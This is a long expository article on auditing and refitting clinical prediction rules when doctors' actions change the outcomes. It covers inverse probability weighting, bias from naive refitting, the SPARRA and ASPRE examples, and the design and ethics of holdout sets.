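This is inverse probability weighting. It seems like a long way round, since 80 out of 200 is already 40%, but it becomes necessary when doctors treat some kinds of patient more readily than others. Suppose half of the 1,000 are frail, the rule ignores frailty, and doctors treat more of the frail patients:

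| | Frail | Not frail | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| True untreated risk | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Share treated | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Untreated patients | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Events among the untreated | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Weight for each untreated patient | 10 | 3.33 | |
| Weighted events | 250 | 150 | 400 |

The untreated patients now have an event rate of 35%, because most of them are not frail. Weighting brings back the right answer, 40%. In symbols, if $Y_i$ is 1 when patient $i$ has the event and $e(L_i)$ is the probability of treatment for someone with recorded characteristics $L_i$, the estimated untreated risk among $n$ patients is

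$$\hat r_0=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{untreated}}\frac{Y_i}{1-e(L_i)}$$

An auditor can instead fit an outcome model to the untreated patients and apply it to everyone. Here the model would predict 50% for frail patients and 30% for the others, for an average of 40%. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) shows how to use either method for calibration, and defines a corresponding AUC as the one an auditor would see if everyone had the same specified treatment.

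Researchers have used the shortcut of looking only at patients who happened to go untreated. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, tested it on simulated data in which the predictions were correct. The shortcut made the predictions for untreated patients look miscalibrated and overstated their discrimination, while weighting assessed both correctly.

### Where weighting fails

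Weighting depends on three assumptions, as well as a correct model of who gets treated.

*Exchangeability* means that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the treated and the untreated would have had the same risk without treatment. Suppose instead that doctors skip treatment for patients who look well, and nobody records how patients look. The 200 untreated patients have a true risk of 25%, and the 800 treated patients would have had a risk of 43.75% without treatment, so the average is still 40%. Fifty of the untreated patients have the event. The auditor weights each by five, gets 250 events among 1,000 patients, and wrongly concludes that the true risk is 25% and the rule greatly overstates it. The records would not reveal the mistake, but the auditor can report how much healthier the untreated patients would have to be to explain the apparent overstatement, and ask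 the doctors whether that is believable.

*Positivity* means that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If doctors treat all 1,000 patients, 200 have the event, but there are no untreated patients to weight, so the formula divides by zero. The estimate is also unreliable when very few patients go untreated. If doctors treat 990, each of the other ten counts for 100 people, and two events among them instead of the expected four would change the estimated risk without treatment from 40% to 20%. The problem is worse when doctors trust the rule, because they follow it more closely.

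*Consistency* means that "no treatment" in the records is the same as "no treatment" in the question. It fails if patients recorded as untreated got closer monitoring or a different drug.

When doctors treat everyone, a 20% event rate could come from an untreated risk of 40% that treatment halved, a risk of 25% that treatment cut by a fifth, or a risk of 20% and a treatment that had no effect. Some researchers assume the model is right, use it to predict what would have happened to treated patients under the old treatment, and take the difference from the observed outcomes as the effect of the new one. According to *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025), this estimate can be unbiased if the model predicts well in the relevant patients. An audit is trying to establish whether the model does predict well, so the auditor has to get the treatment effect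 from another source, such as a randomised trial.

### Treatment that starts later

Many rules predict events over years, and some patients start treatment after the day of the score. A patient who starts a drug in the third year has been both untreated and treated during the prediction period. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* discusses this problem, called treatment drop-in, and notes that excluding people already on treatment at the start does not solve it.

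Keogh and van Geloven's method is to stop following each patient at the moment he or she departs from the treatment plan in question, which they call artificial censoring. Similar patients who stay on the plan then get more weight to make up for the loss. If $A_s$ is treatment at visit $s$ and $\bar L_s$ is the patient's recorded history up to then, the weight for someone still untreated at time $t$ is

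$$w(t)=\prod_{s\le t}\frac{1}{\Pr(A_s=0\mid \text{untreated so far},\ \bar L_s)}$$

A patient who had an 80% chance of remaining untreated at each of two visits gets a weight of 1/(0.8 × 0.8), or about 1.6. The patient's history has to include anything that changed over time and affected the treatment decision, such as a worsening blood test.

They applied this to US records of 43,190 people who joined the waiting list for a liver transplant. Their models predicted the three-year risk of death, or of removal from the list because of worsening health. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. These averages were close to the observed risk after weighting, which was 0.98 times the predicted risk without a transplant and 1.06 times with one. The models were much better at ranking people by their risk without a transplant (AUC 0.78) than by their risk with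 one (0.55, barely above chance). An auditor who reported a single figure for both would miss that difference.

Keogh and van Geloven deliberately violated their own assumptions in further simulations. The weighted estimates were then biased, but less so than the shortcut's estimates in 58 of 64 comparisons. This is a decent reason to prefer weighting to the shortcut, but not to trust the weighted estimates when the assumptions are doubtful.

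### Correcting the results with a treatment effect

An auditor who has a good estimate of the treatment's effect can work backwards from the event rates. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) developed formulas for this in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, after showing how badly a working model can appear to fail. They simulated clinicians treating more of the patients flagged by a published model that runs on electronic health records. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model had not changed. The AUC can fall so far below 0.5 because successful treatment prevents events among high scorers, so most of the remaining events occur among low scorers.

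Their method begins with the patients the rule did not affect. If a rule influences care only through its alerts, patients without an alert get the same care as before. The negative predictive value, the share of these patients who don't have the event, therefore needs no correction. This would fail if doctors were reassured by the absence of an alert and watched those patients less closely.

For flagged patients, the formula removes the model's effect on the event rate:

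$$\text{PPV}=P(D\mid A)-\frac{CE(M)}{P(A)}$$

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who would have had the event if the hospital had not introduced the model. $D$ is the event, $A$ is an alert, and $CE(M)$ is the change in the overall event rate that the model caused. To estimate $CE(M)$, the auditor multiplies the average effect of treatment on treated patients by the share of all patients treated. The auditor does this separately for the periods before and after the model arrived, then subtracts the earlier result from the later one.

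The 1,000 patients from the example can serve as the flagged group in a hospital with 10,000 patients. Nobody got the treatment before the rule. Now 8% of all patients get it, and it lowers their risk by 20 percentage points, so $CE(M)$ is −1.6 points. Dividing by the 10% of patients who had alerts gives −16 points, and adding 16 points back to the flagged group's 24% gives 40%. If the auditor wrongly believed that treatment lowered risk by 25 points, the result would be 44%.

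The formula gives the risk without the rule, which is not always the untreated risk. If doctors used to treat 300 of these 1,000 patients on their own judgement, the corrected figure is 34%. That is the correct risk under care before the rule, but a doctor deciding whether to treat still needs the untreated risk, which is 40%.

Ansari and colleagues found that their corrected figures closely followed the true ones in simulations with a million patients. The simulations supplied a reliable treatment effect, which a real hospital lacks. When unrecorded differences between patients bias the estimate of that effect, the error in the PPV grows with the number of extra treatments per alert. The error would be close to zero if a model only changed who got a fixed number of intensive-care beds, provided the bias stayed the same. That condition seems doubtful, because changing which patients get the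 beds may also change how they differ from the rest.

### Rules that forecast each course of treatment

Auditing is easier when a rule gives separate predictions with and without treatment. In the example, such a rule would predict 20% for the 800 treated patients and 40% for the 200 untreated ones, and each patient's outcome would test one of the two predictions. The auditor doesn't need weights, though exchangeability still matters.

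Adding treatment as a predictor is not enough to build such a rule, because doctors give treatment to sicker people and a regression may then associate it with higher risk. Developers can instead fix the treatment's coefficient at a value from randomised trials. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, found that this produces errors at the second visit. Suppose a man with a systolic blood pressure of 140 has a 20% risk of heart disease, and a drug that works only by lowering blood pressure would cut that risk by a fifth, to 16%. He takes the drug and returns with a pressure of 130. The model now counts the drug's benefit twice, once through his lower blood pressure and again through the treatment coefficient, and predicts about 13% instead of 16%.

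Their remedy is to keep using the pre-treatment value, 140, which assumes that his blood pressure would not have changed without treatment. They tried this and more flexible versions on the records of 4 million people in the UK. A version that fixed the effects of several risk factors at their causal values had an average calibration error of 0.5 percentage points, and adding an ordinary predictive model for the first visit reduced that to 0.1.

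Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, studied how to detect when a rule of this type deteriorates. Their example is a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmission within 30 days, with and without an early follow-up appointment. Each monitoring method adds up the model's errors over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. In simulations, a method that ignored the appointments' effect was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. The most powerful method checked for predictions that were too extreme in any subgroup, and it did not need the positivity assumption.

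Randomising the appointments sped up detection when the model had gone wrong about patients with appointments. It slowed detection when the error concerned patients without them, because more patients went without appointments under ordinary care than under randomisation. Feng and colleagues point out that an auditor can give less weight to subgroups in which nearly everyone gets the same treatment, or drop them. The audit then covers only the remaining patients, and the auditor should state this in the report.

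### Whether using the rule helps

None of these methods shows that patients are better off, because showing that requires a comparison with care that did not involve the rule.

Auditors can estimate a rule's effect by comparing hospitals that adopt it at different times. Suppose the event rate among eligible patients falls from 30% to 24% at a hospital that starts using the rule, and from 29% to 27% over the same months at one that has not. The estimated benefit is the difference between the two falls, four percentage points. This assumes that, without the rule, the event rate would have changed by the same amount at both hospitals. The assumption fails if the first hospital adopted the rule after an unusually bad year, or hired more nurses at the same time. If the second hospital later adopts the rule and sees a similar fall, the evidence that the rule caused the benefit is stronger.

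A randomised trial avoids that assumption by letting chance decide which clinicians see the score. Ansari and colleagues object that once a rule is part of standard care, hiding it may put patients at risk. The objection has force when there is good evidence that the rule helps. Where there is none, it takes for granted what the trial would test. (Patients whose clinicians do not see the score can also supply data for refitting.)

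Either comparison measures the rule's effect as a particular group of people used it. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the rule's recommendation, the clinician's intended decision and the treatment the patient receives. In its example, the rule recommends treatment for two equally large groups of patients, but treatment helps only one, lowering its risk by 20 percentage points. If clinicians follow the advice for 90% of the group that benefits and 50% of the other, overall adherence is 70%. Swapping the two percentages leaves adherence at 70% but raises the overall event rate by four percentage points. A trial result from one hospital may therefore not apply at another with the same rule and overall adherence.

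### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

An auditor may not know whether a rule's predictions affect outcomes at all. Comparing flagged with unflagged patients can't settle it, since any rule that predicts well will separate people with different risks. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test called OP-AB that assigns the predictions at random:

1. For each person, toss a fair coin to choose the prediction, 0 or 1.
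2. Let people act on that prediction, and record whether the outcome occurs.
3. Count the outcomes in each group, and compare the groups with a standard test such as chi-squared.
4. If the p-value is at or below a chosen threshold, usually 0.05, conclude that predictions affect outcomes.

The threshold limits false alarms to about 5% when predictions have no effect. It does not guarantee that the test will find a real effect. For that, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of people needed in each group as

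$$N=3.841\times\frac{2\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the outcome rates after each prediction and $\bar\alpha$ is their average. For rates of 40% and 20%, this gives 41 people per group. For 10% and 8%, it gives nearly 1,600. These numbers are too low for planning a study, because they only bring the average result up to the significance threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Finding the first effect four times out of five takes about 80 people per group.

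The experiments mostly used artificial effects added to public datasets. The one case study with real responses used data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Gower-Winter and Krempl treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They did not find an effect in the women's data (p = 0.87), but they did in the men's (p = 0.014). This effect was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. A position on a web page is also not much like a medical forecast.

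A negative result can also mislead because benefits to some patients and harms to others can cancel out, as they can in a calibration check. A positive result shows only that predictions affect outcomes, not whether they help. Few hospitals would agree to give doctors random forecasts about sick patients. Randomly hiding a real score is easier to defend and more useful, because it tests whether showing the score helps patients.

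### Bounds for a rule that nobody has put on trial

Developers often update a rule after its trial, and a new trial for every version is rarely practical. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, calculate a best and a worst case for the new version from the old trial's data. They first work out what the new version would have predicted for each person in the trial, and then rely on these main assumptions:

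- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.
- People trust a more accurate model more, which improves outcomes when it is right and worsens them when it is wrong.
- A neutral prediction, such as no alert, has the same effect whichever model makes it.
- The prediction does not change the true answer that it is trying to predict.

When the new version agrees with a model in the trial, the outcomes under that model limit the range of outcomes the new version could produce. When it correctly raises an alert that no earlier model raised, the outcome should be at least as good as it would have been without the alert. When no assumption applies, the method uses the worst or best possible outcome.

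They tested this with data from a randomised trial that showed risk scores to some judges before bail decisions, but simulated the judges' responses and the defendants' behaviour. Outcome scores ran from 0 to 1, with higher scores for court appearances and a small deduction for requiring bail. In one experiment, the old model raised alerts for 28% of defendants and the new one for 80%. The bounds were 0.43 and 0.76, and the true value was 0.73. An earlier method gave an interval more than twice as wide.

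The method also works with records from before any model was in use, and in one such experiment the bounds were 0.62 and 0.76. With such records, however, the interval always includes the average outcome without the model. The method assumes that correct alerts do no harm and incorrect ones do no good, so the worst case is never above the old average and the best case is never below it. Old records can therefore put bounds on how much good or harm a new rule might do, but cannot show whether it will help or harm.

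The assumptions suit diagnosis better than prognosis. A doctor's reading of an X-ray does not change whether the patient has pneumonia, and someone can check the diagnosis later. With a rule that guides preventive treatment, the correct answer depends on whether the patient would have had the event if untreated, which no one can observe once the patient is treated. The first assumption can fail too. In the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a correct forecast of short survival leads doctors to withhold a treatment that would have helped. Zhang and colleagues provide tests that can use trial data to show that some of the assumptions are false, though passing the tests does not prove the assumptions true.

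### What the log must contain

Suppose an auditor finds a patient with a high score and no treatment. The doctor may never have seen the score, which points to a problem with the software or the workflow. The doctor may have seen it and disagreed, which perhaps points to a problem with the rule. Or the doctor may have ordered the treatment and the patient refused it, which points to neither. If the database holds only scores, treatments and outcomes, the auditor can't tell which of these happened.

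The log must therefore record the score at the time of the doctor's decision, along with the inputs that produced it. An auditor can often recalculate a score years later, but Yang and colleagues stress that this does not show that anyone saw it. A record that the score appeared on a screen still does not show whether the doctor used it. An entry showing that the doctor reviewed the recommendation before making the final decision is better evidence.

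The log should record the intended action separately from the treatment the patient received, with the time of each and the reason for any departure from the advice. Agreement between advice and treatment is a poor substitute. In a simple model from Yang and colleagues, clinicians follow the advice with probability $\alpha$ and patients receive the intended treatment with probability $\beta$, so treatment matches advice with probability

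$$\alpha\beta+(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$$

If both probabilities are 90%, the match is 82%. It would also be 82% if clinicians followed the advice 82% of the time and every patient received the intended treatment.

Recording doctors' reasons is especially valuable because it can capture differences between patients that the data would otherwise miss. If doctors had noted "looks well" when they left the 200 patients untreated, the auditor could have compared those patients with treated patients who also looked well, provided there were any.

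Finally, each entry needs to record the version of the rule in force, including its threshold. If a hospital lowers its threshold from 40% to 30% in March, a patient with a score of 35% is not flagged in February but is flagged in April. Without the version, an auditor who applied the 30% threshold to the February entry would wrongly count the doctor's decision not to treat as a refusal to follow the rule's advice.

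## Refitting a rule, and holding some people out of it

Rules go out of date as populations age and treatments improve, and the usual remedy is to refit them to recent records. If doctors have been acting on the rule, the refitted version estimates something different from the original.

Suppose a certain kind of patient has a 50% risk of some event if untreated, and treatment lowers it to 10%. A hospital introduces a rule that correctly gives these patients a score of 50%, and doctors treat them all. Over the next few years 10% of them have the event, so a new version of the rule fitted to data from those years gives them a score of 10%. This score is correct while the old version stays in use, because it is the risk of a patient whose doctor has seen a score of 50% and acted on it. But once the hospital replaces the old version with the new one, doctors see 10% and treat none of these patients,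 and half of them have the event.

This is naive refitting: fitting a new version as if the old one had not influenced the records. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, express the difference in symbols. Let $Y$ be 1 if the patient has the event, $X$ the patient's recorded characteristics and $\rho_0$ the first version of the rule. The first version estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$, the risk given those characteristics. A version refitted while the first is in use estimates

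$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid X,\ \mathrm{do}[\rho_0(X)]\big]$$

where $\mathrm{do}[\rho_0(X)]$ means that the hospital has calculated the first score and shown it to doctors.

The error can affect a single risk factor. Liley and colleagues imagine a drug that makes emergency admission more likely. The first version gives people on the drug higher scores, and doctors take them off it. The records list each patient's medicines on the day of the score, so people on the drug appear to do fairly well, and the second version underestimates the drug's danger. Doctors who rely on it may then leave patients on the drug.

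Naive refitting does no harm if nobody acts on the score. For example, a surgeon might use EuroSCORE II only to tell patients their risk of dying during or soon after heart surgery.

### Refitting again and again

Liley and colleagues also worked out what happens when a hospital refits repeatedly. They divide a patient's characteristics into those that nobody can change, such as age ($x^s$), those that doctors can change, such as current medicines ($x^a$), and those that the rule does not record ($X^\ell$). The function $f$ gives the chance of the event, and $g^a$ and $g^\ell$ give the patient's characteristics after doctors have responded to a score. Successive versions of the rule are then

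$$\rho_0=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x^s,x^a,X^\ell)\big]$$

$$\rho_e=\mathbb{E}\big[f\big(x^s,\;g^a(\rho_{e-1},x^a),\;g^\ell(\rho_{e-1},X^\ell)\big)\big]=h(\rho_{e-1})$$

Each version predicts the risk that results when doctors act on the version before it, and $h$ converts one version's score into the next version's. Each refit uses only the latest period's records. We make the generous assumptions that every refit is perfectly accurate and that a new group of similar patients arrives each period, so any trouble comes from the refitting itself.

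A higher score leads to more treatment and therefore to a lower risk, so $h$ slopes downward and exactly one score, $z_0$, equals the risk that results from it. The scores settle at $z_0$ if raising the score by one point always lowers the resulting risk by less than one point. If it lowers the risk by more than one point near $z_0$, each version overshoots by more than the last, until the scores alternate between two values. How far the risk falls depends on how much doctors change a patient's characteristics when the score rises, and on how much those changes lower the risk.

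Both patterns can occur with the same patients, whose risk is 50% if untreated and 10% if treated. Suppose first that doctors treat a share of these patients equal to the score, so that a score of $\rho$ produces a risk of $0.5-0.4\rho$. Suppose instead that they treat everyone with a score above 30% and nobody else.

| Version | Treatment in proportion to the score | Treatment only above 30% |
|---|---|---|
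| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 30% | 10% |
| Third | 38% | 50% |
| Fourth | 35% | 10% |
| Long run | Settles near 36% | Keeps alternating |

With proportional treatment, a one-point rise in the score lowers the risk by only 0.4 points, so the scores converge to 36%. That figure is an average of treated patients at 10% and untreated patients at 50%, and it is not the untreated risk of any patient. The final version is perfectly calibrated and performatively stable, so neither a calibration check nor another refit would reveal a problem. Under the first version, doctors treated half of these patients, and 30 in 100 had the event. Now they treat about a third, and 36 in 100 have it.

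With the cutoff, the second version stops all treatment and the third brings it back. Over many periods, the average is 30 events per 100 patients, whereas it would have been 10 if the hospital had kept the first version.

The theorem assumes that doctors respond smoothly, so it doesn't cover a strict cutoff, but a steep response has much the same effect. Suppose doctors treat nobody at a score of 20%, everybody at 40%, and a steadily rising share in between. Refitting a score of 30% would give 30% again. But starting from 31%, successive refits would give 28%, 34%, 22% and 46%, and then alternate between 10% and 50% as before.

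Real hospitals may see smaller swings in the score, but it will still be wrong. If doctors follow the advice for only 40% of patients above the cutoff, the risk of that group is 34%, and the score stays there. A hospital might also refit to all its records so far rather than only the latest batch. With batches of equal size, the scores then run 50%, 30%, 37%, 30%, 34%, 30%. The doctors are still treating everybody in one period and nobody in the next, even though the scores look steady.

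### A better method that looks worse

Naive refitting can also lead a hospital to reject a better statistical method. Liley and colleagues simulated a crude first version that gave every patient one of only two scores, and a second version that used logistic regression, which suited the simulated data much better. When both were fitted to records without interventions, the average error was 12.4 percentage points for the crude version and 5.6 for the regression. But when the regression was fitted to records made while doctors acted on the crude version, its average error was 21.5 points. A hospital comparing the two would probably keep the crude version, even though the records caused the regression's larger error.

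The simulated doctors could shift a risk factor by up to three standard deviations, a very large effect, so the size of the reversal in the simulation is not a guide to its size in real hospitals.

### Two simulations with intensive care records

Early evidence on medical data came from simulations in which researchers took real patient records and changed the outcomes as if doctors had used a model. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) did this with intensive care records from a public database. They found that if clinicians fully trust the model, its false positive rate (the share of patients without the outcome whom it wrongly flags) "grows uncontrollably" with the number of updates.

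Here the predictions corrupt the records directly. If a model wrongly flags five healthy patients as ill and their doctors accept the predictions, the records list five false cases. The next version learns from those cases that similar people are ill, and adds mistakes of its own. This result depends on the extreme assumption that clinicians adopt every prediction, but Adam and colleagues also examined how changes in clinicians' trust affect the growth in errors. As a remedy, they proposed discarding records that are likely to be mislabeled.

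Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, studied the opposite effect, in which a successful warning removes a case from the records. They used about 130,000 critical care admissions from two health systems and varied the share of correct warnings that prevented the outcome, from 5% to 75%. In the first of three scenarios, a hospital repeatedly retrains a model that predicts death. In the second, it builds a model for death after warnings from a model for acute kidney injury have already prevented some deaths. In the third, it runs both models at once, and acting on one prediction makes the other invalid.

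The study appeared in a medical journal in 2023. The ranges in the middle column come from HealthDay (2023), and the examples come from the 2022 preprint.

| Scenario | Loss reported in 2023 | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once | 9–39% of specificity | 0.44 to 0.27 |
| Building a mortality model after a kidney model | 8–15% of specificity | 0.63 to 0.54 |
| Running both models at once | 1–28% of effective accuracy | 0.49 to 0.35 |

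Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. The percentages are relative, so a 39% loss means that specificity fell by 17 percentage points and the share of survivors falsely flagged rose from 56% to 73%. That seems a surprisingly large drop, given that only one correct warning in 20 prevented a death.

An assumption about neglect may explain part of the models' decline after retraining. Vaid and colleagues assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly cleared came to harm because staff paid them less attention. They also reset the threshold after every update so that the model still flagged 90% of deaths. Suppose that 200 of 2,000 patients would die, and the model flags 180 of them and clears 900 survivors. If staff prevent 5% of the flagged deaths, 171 flagged deaths and 20 missed ones remain, so the model still catches 89.5%. Neglect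 then adds nine deaths among the cleared patients, which lowers the figure to 85.5%. To get back to 90%, the hospital has to lower the threshold and flag many more people who will survive. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining impaired the models even without neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

The losses in the third scenario are partly due to how the simulation defined an invalid prediction. It counted a prediction as invalid whenever doctors had already acted on the other model's prediction, even if the patient's risk had changed little.

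Vaid and colleagues tried two repairs, but neither fully corrected the losses. One gave the model an extra input recording whether doctors had acted on an earlier prediction for the patient. The other dropped patients from the data if doctors had done so. This removes mainly people whom the model correctly identified as high-risk, so the remaining records contain even fewer examples of the outcome.

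### A score already in use across Scotland

SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Scotland's public health agency calculates it every month for most of the population, and general practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and offer extra care. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13, and its coefficients stayed the same for a decade.

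In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) fitted version 4 to the records of 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018. GPs could see version 3 scores throughout that time. If extra care kept some high-scoring patients out of hospital, version 4 assigns such patients a lower risk than they would have without that care.

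Version 4 ranked patients better than version 3, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.78. Among the 50,000 people with the highest scores, version 4 identified about 4,000 more who later had an emergency admission or died. However, the comparison may be biased towards version 4. When a GP used version 3 to prevent an admission, that patient counts as a false alarm for version 3, whereas version 4 was fitted to records that already reflected the prevented admission.

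SPARRA shows that the problem arises in a national system, but its developers cannot tell how large the problem is because they have no recent Scottish data from practices without the score.

The developers proposed giving GPs the higher of the version 3 and version 4 scores as a safeguard. If version 3 gives someone 40% and extra care has brought the observed risk down to 25%, version 4 gives 25% and the GP still sees 40%. The developers found that this slightly worsened both discrimination and calibration on the records they had. The safeguard also keeps any mistake in version 3 that made a score too high. If someone's risk without the score has risen to 60% since 2012 and extra care lowers it to 45%, the GP sees 45%, which is still too low.

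Ideally, GPs would act on version 3 first and then on version 4, because version 4 estimates the risk that remains after they have acted on version 3. The developers considered this impractical. According to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, an undated page by part of the team, version 4 would soon replace version 3. If GPs see only version 4, the change is a naive replacement.

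### How a holdout set works

A hospital can avoid the problem by keeping some people out of the rule's reach. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, set out the procedure:

1. Shortly before a refit is due, choose a random group of people and do not calculate their scores.
2. Let doctors treat them as they would if the rule did not exist.
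3. Fit the new version only to this group's records.
4. Use the new version for everyone else, and draw a new holdout set before the next refit.

People who had a score but went untreated are not a substitute, because doctors usually had reasons not to treat them.

In the earlier example, refitting to a holdout set recovers the 50% risk if doctors treat patients only in response to the score, however many times the hospital has refitted before. If doctors would have treated a quarter of these patients on their own judgement, the holdout set gives 40%. This is the risk under care without the rule, which is what Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues want. A hospital that needs the untreated risk still has to correct for the treatments held-out patients received. Weighting should be easier in a holdout set, because doctors have not been following the rule's advice and have probably left more high-risk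 patients untreated.

The method can also fail if doctors have used a rule for so long that they can guess a held-out patient's score. One solution is to hold out whole practices, so that no doctor treats both scored and held-out patients, but this works only if doctors in those practices stop applying what they learned from the rule.

### How many people to hold out

A small holdout set produces an inaccurate new version, while a large one deprives more people of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

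$$\ell(n)=k_1n+k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $n$ the number held out, $k_1$ the average cost for a held-out person and $k_2(n)$ the average cost for someone who gets a score fitted to $n$ records. The cost can be the number of people who have the event. Adding records improves the score by less and less, so at some size the gain to everyone else no longer justifies holding out one more person.

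They applied this to ASPRE, a score based partly on early ultrasound scans that estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks itself, so doctors give it only to women with high scores. The example has 80,000 pregnancies a year and a refit every five years, so each version of the score covers 400,000 pregnancies. The best size for the held-out group was 10,271 women by one method of calculation and 13,313 by the other, both about 3% of the total. The expected number of cases over five years was almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164. Since the original data were not available, these figures come partly from synthetic records made to resemble them.

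The total cost changes little near the best holdout set size, but it can rise quickly if the set is much too small. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore advise choosing a size slightly too large.

They also proved a result about how costs grow with population. They measure cost against a perfect score, and assume that risks drift steadily and that a score's squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of records. Suppose $N$ people arrive each year, each holdout set has about $N^a$ people, and the hospital refits about $N^b$ times a year. Leaving constants aside, there are three costs:

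- Held-out people cost $N^{a+b}$ a year.
- Errors from fitting to a limited number of records cost $N^{1-a}$.
- Drift between refits costs $N^{1-b}$.

Setting $a$ and $b$ to one third makes all three equal to $N^{2/3}$, the lowest rate this strategy can reach. If the population is 1,000 times larger, each holdout set is ten times larger, the hospital refits ten times as often, and the total cost is 100 times larger, so the cost per person falls by 90%. If the hospital never refits, or refits naively, the total cost grows at least in proportion to the population, so it would be at least 1,000 times larger.

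The $N^{2/3}$ rate depends on refitting more and more often. It no longer applies on a fixed schedule, such as every five years, because the loss from drift then also grows in proportion to the population. Using a holdout set is still close to the best any method could do on that schedule. Very frequent refits are difficult when outcomes are slow to appear. A score for one-year risk needs a year of follow-up before its holdout set is complete, and a score for ten-year risk needs ten.

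### The people who go without

If the rule works, people in the holdout set miss out on its benefit. Researchers justify an ordinary drug trial partly on the ground that nobody yet knows whether the drug is better, a condition called equipoise. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that this justification is mostly unavailable for holdout sets. It applies only until studies establish whether the rule helps. If they show that it does, equipoise no longer exists, and if they show that it doesn't, the hospital has no reason to use the rule.

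Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that having no holdout set also harms patients, because everyone then gets less accurate scores. They conclude that considering one is "an ethical imperative". In their pre-eclampsia example, they put the risk without ASPRE at 2.2% in one calculation and 2.35% in another. With 10,271 women held out, the risk for women with a score is about 2.04%. That implies between 17 and 32 extra cases in the holdout set over five years. By the same arithmetic, holding these women out reduces the total number of cases if the loss it prevents is more than about 2.6% of ASPRE's benefit to everyone else.

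The reply treats one person's case as interchangeable with another's. If a hospital holds a woman out during her only pregnancy, she does not benefit from a better score later. The problem is less severe in Scotland, where someone held out of SPARRA this year could benefit from the improved version next year.

How the hospital chooses people also matters. Chislett and colleagues compare three methods:

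| Who is held out | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen individuals, without asking them | The group represents everyone the rule serves | Patients lose the score without having agreed to it |
| Randomly chosen practices or areas, without asking individuals | Patients in the same place get the same care | Care depends on where people live, and the chosen places may be unusual |
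| Volunteers | Patients agree to go without the score | Volunteers differ from other patients, so the new version may be less accurate |

Asking patients for consent undermines the purpose of the group, though it is the obvious answer to the ethical objection. Not asking may damage trust in the health service if patients later find out. Chislett and colleagues think no method is acceptable everywhere, and that consent does not justify exposing people to serious harm.

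They consider a holdout set defensible for SPARRA. An emergency admission within a year is rarely an immediate danger, and GPs know a lot about their patients without the score, so withholding it is likely to do little harm. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff. A missed warning could be fatal, and very sick patients cannot freely consent. They call holding such patients out "a gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent.

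That verdict assumes that the alerts help patients, which a trial might first have to establish. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that their reply fails if the alerts do help. In their formula, $k_1$ is infinite in a setting where even one person must not go without a score, so no improvement for other people can make up for withholding one. Unfortunately, inaccurate scores usually do the most damage where withholding a score is most dangerous.

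### Other ways to keep a rule current

A hospital can decide not to refit. Suppose the old score is 50% for a group of patients, doctors treat half of them in response, and treatment cuts the risk by four fifths. The true untreated risk may have changed in the meantime.

| True untreated risk now | Score if nobody refits | Score after one naive refit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
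| 40% | 50% | 24% |
| 30% | 50% | 18% |

Naive refitting comes closer to the truth only if the untreated risk has fallen below about 36%. It would do better if the treatment were less effective. The choice also depends on whether it is worse to treat people unnecessarily because their scores are too high or to miss people who need treatment because their scores are too low.

Some rules keep performing well without refitting. The SPARRA developers fitted a model to data from 2014, kept its coefficients fixed, and found no significant loss of performance up to 2017, as long as they recalculated each person's score from current records. This is decent evidence that Scotland could wait a few years between refits. However, all the tests used records from when version 3 was in use, so they can't show whether the risk people would have faced without the score had changed.

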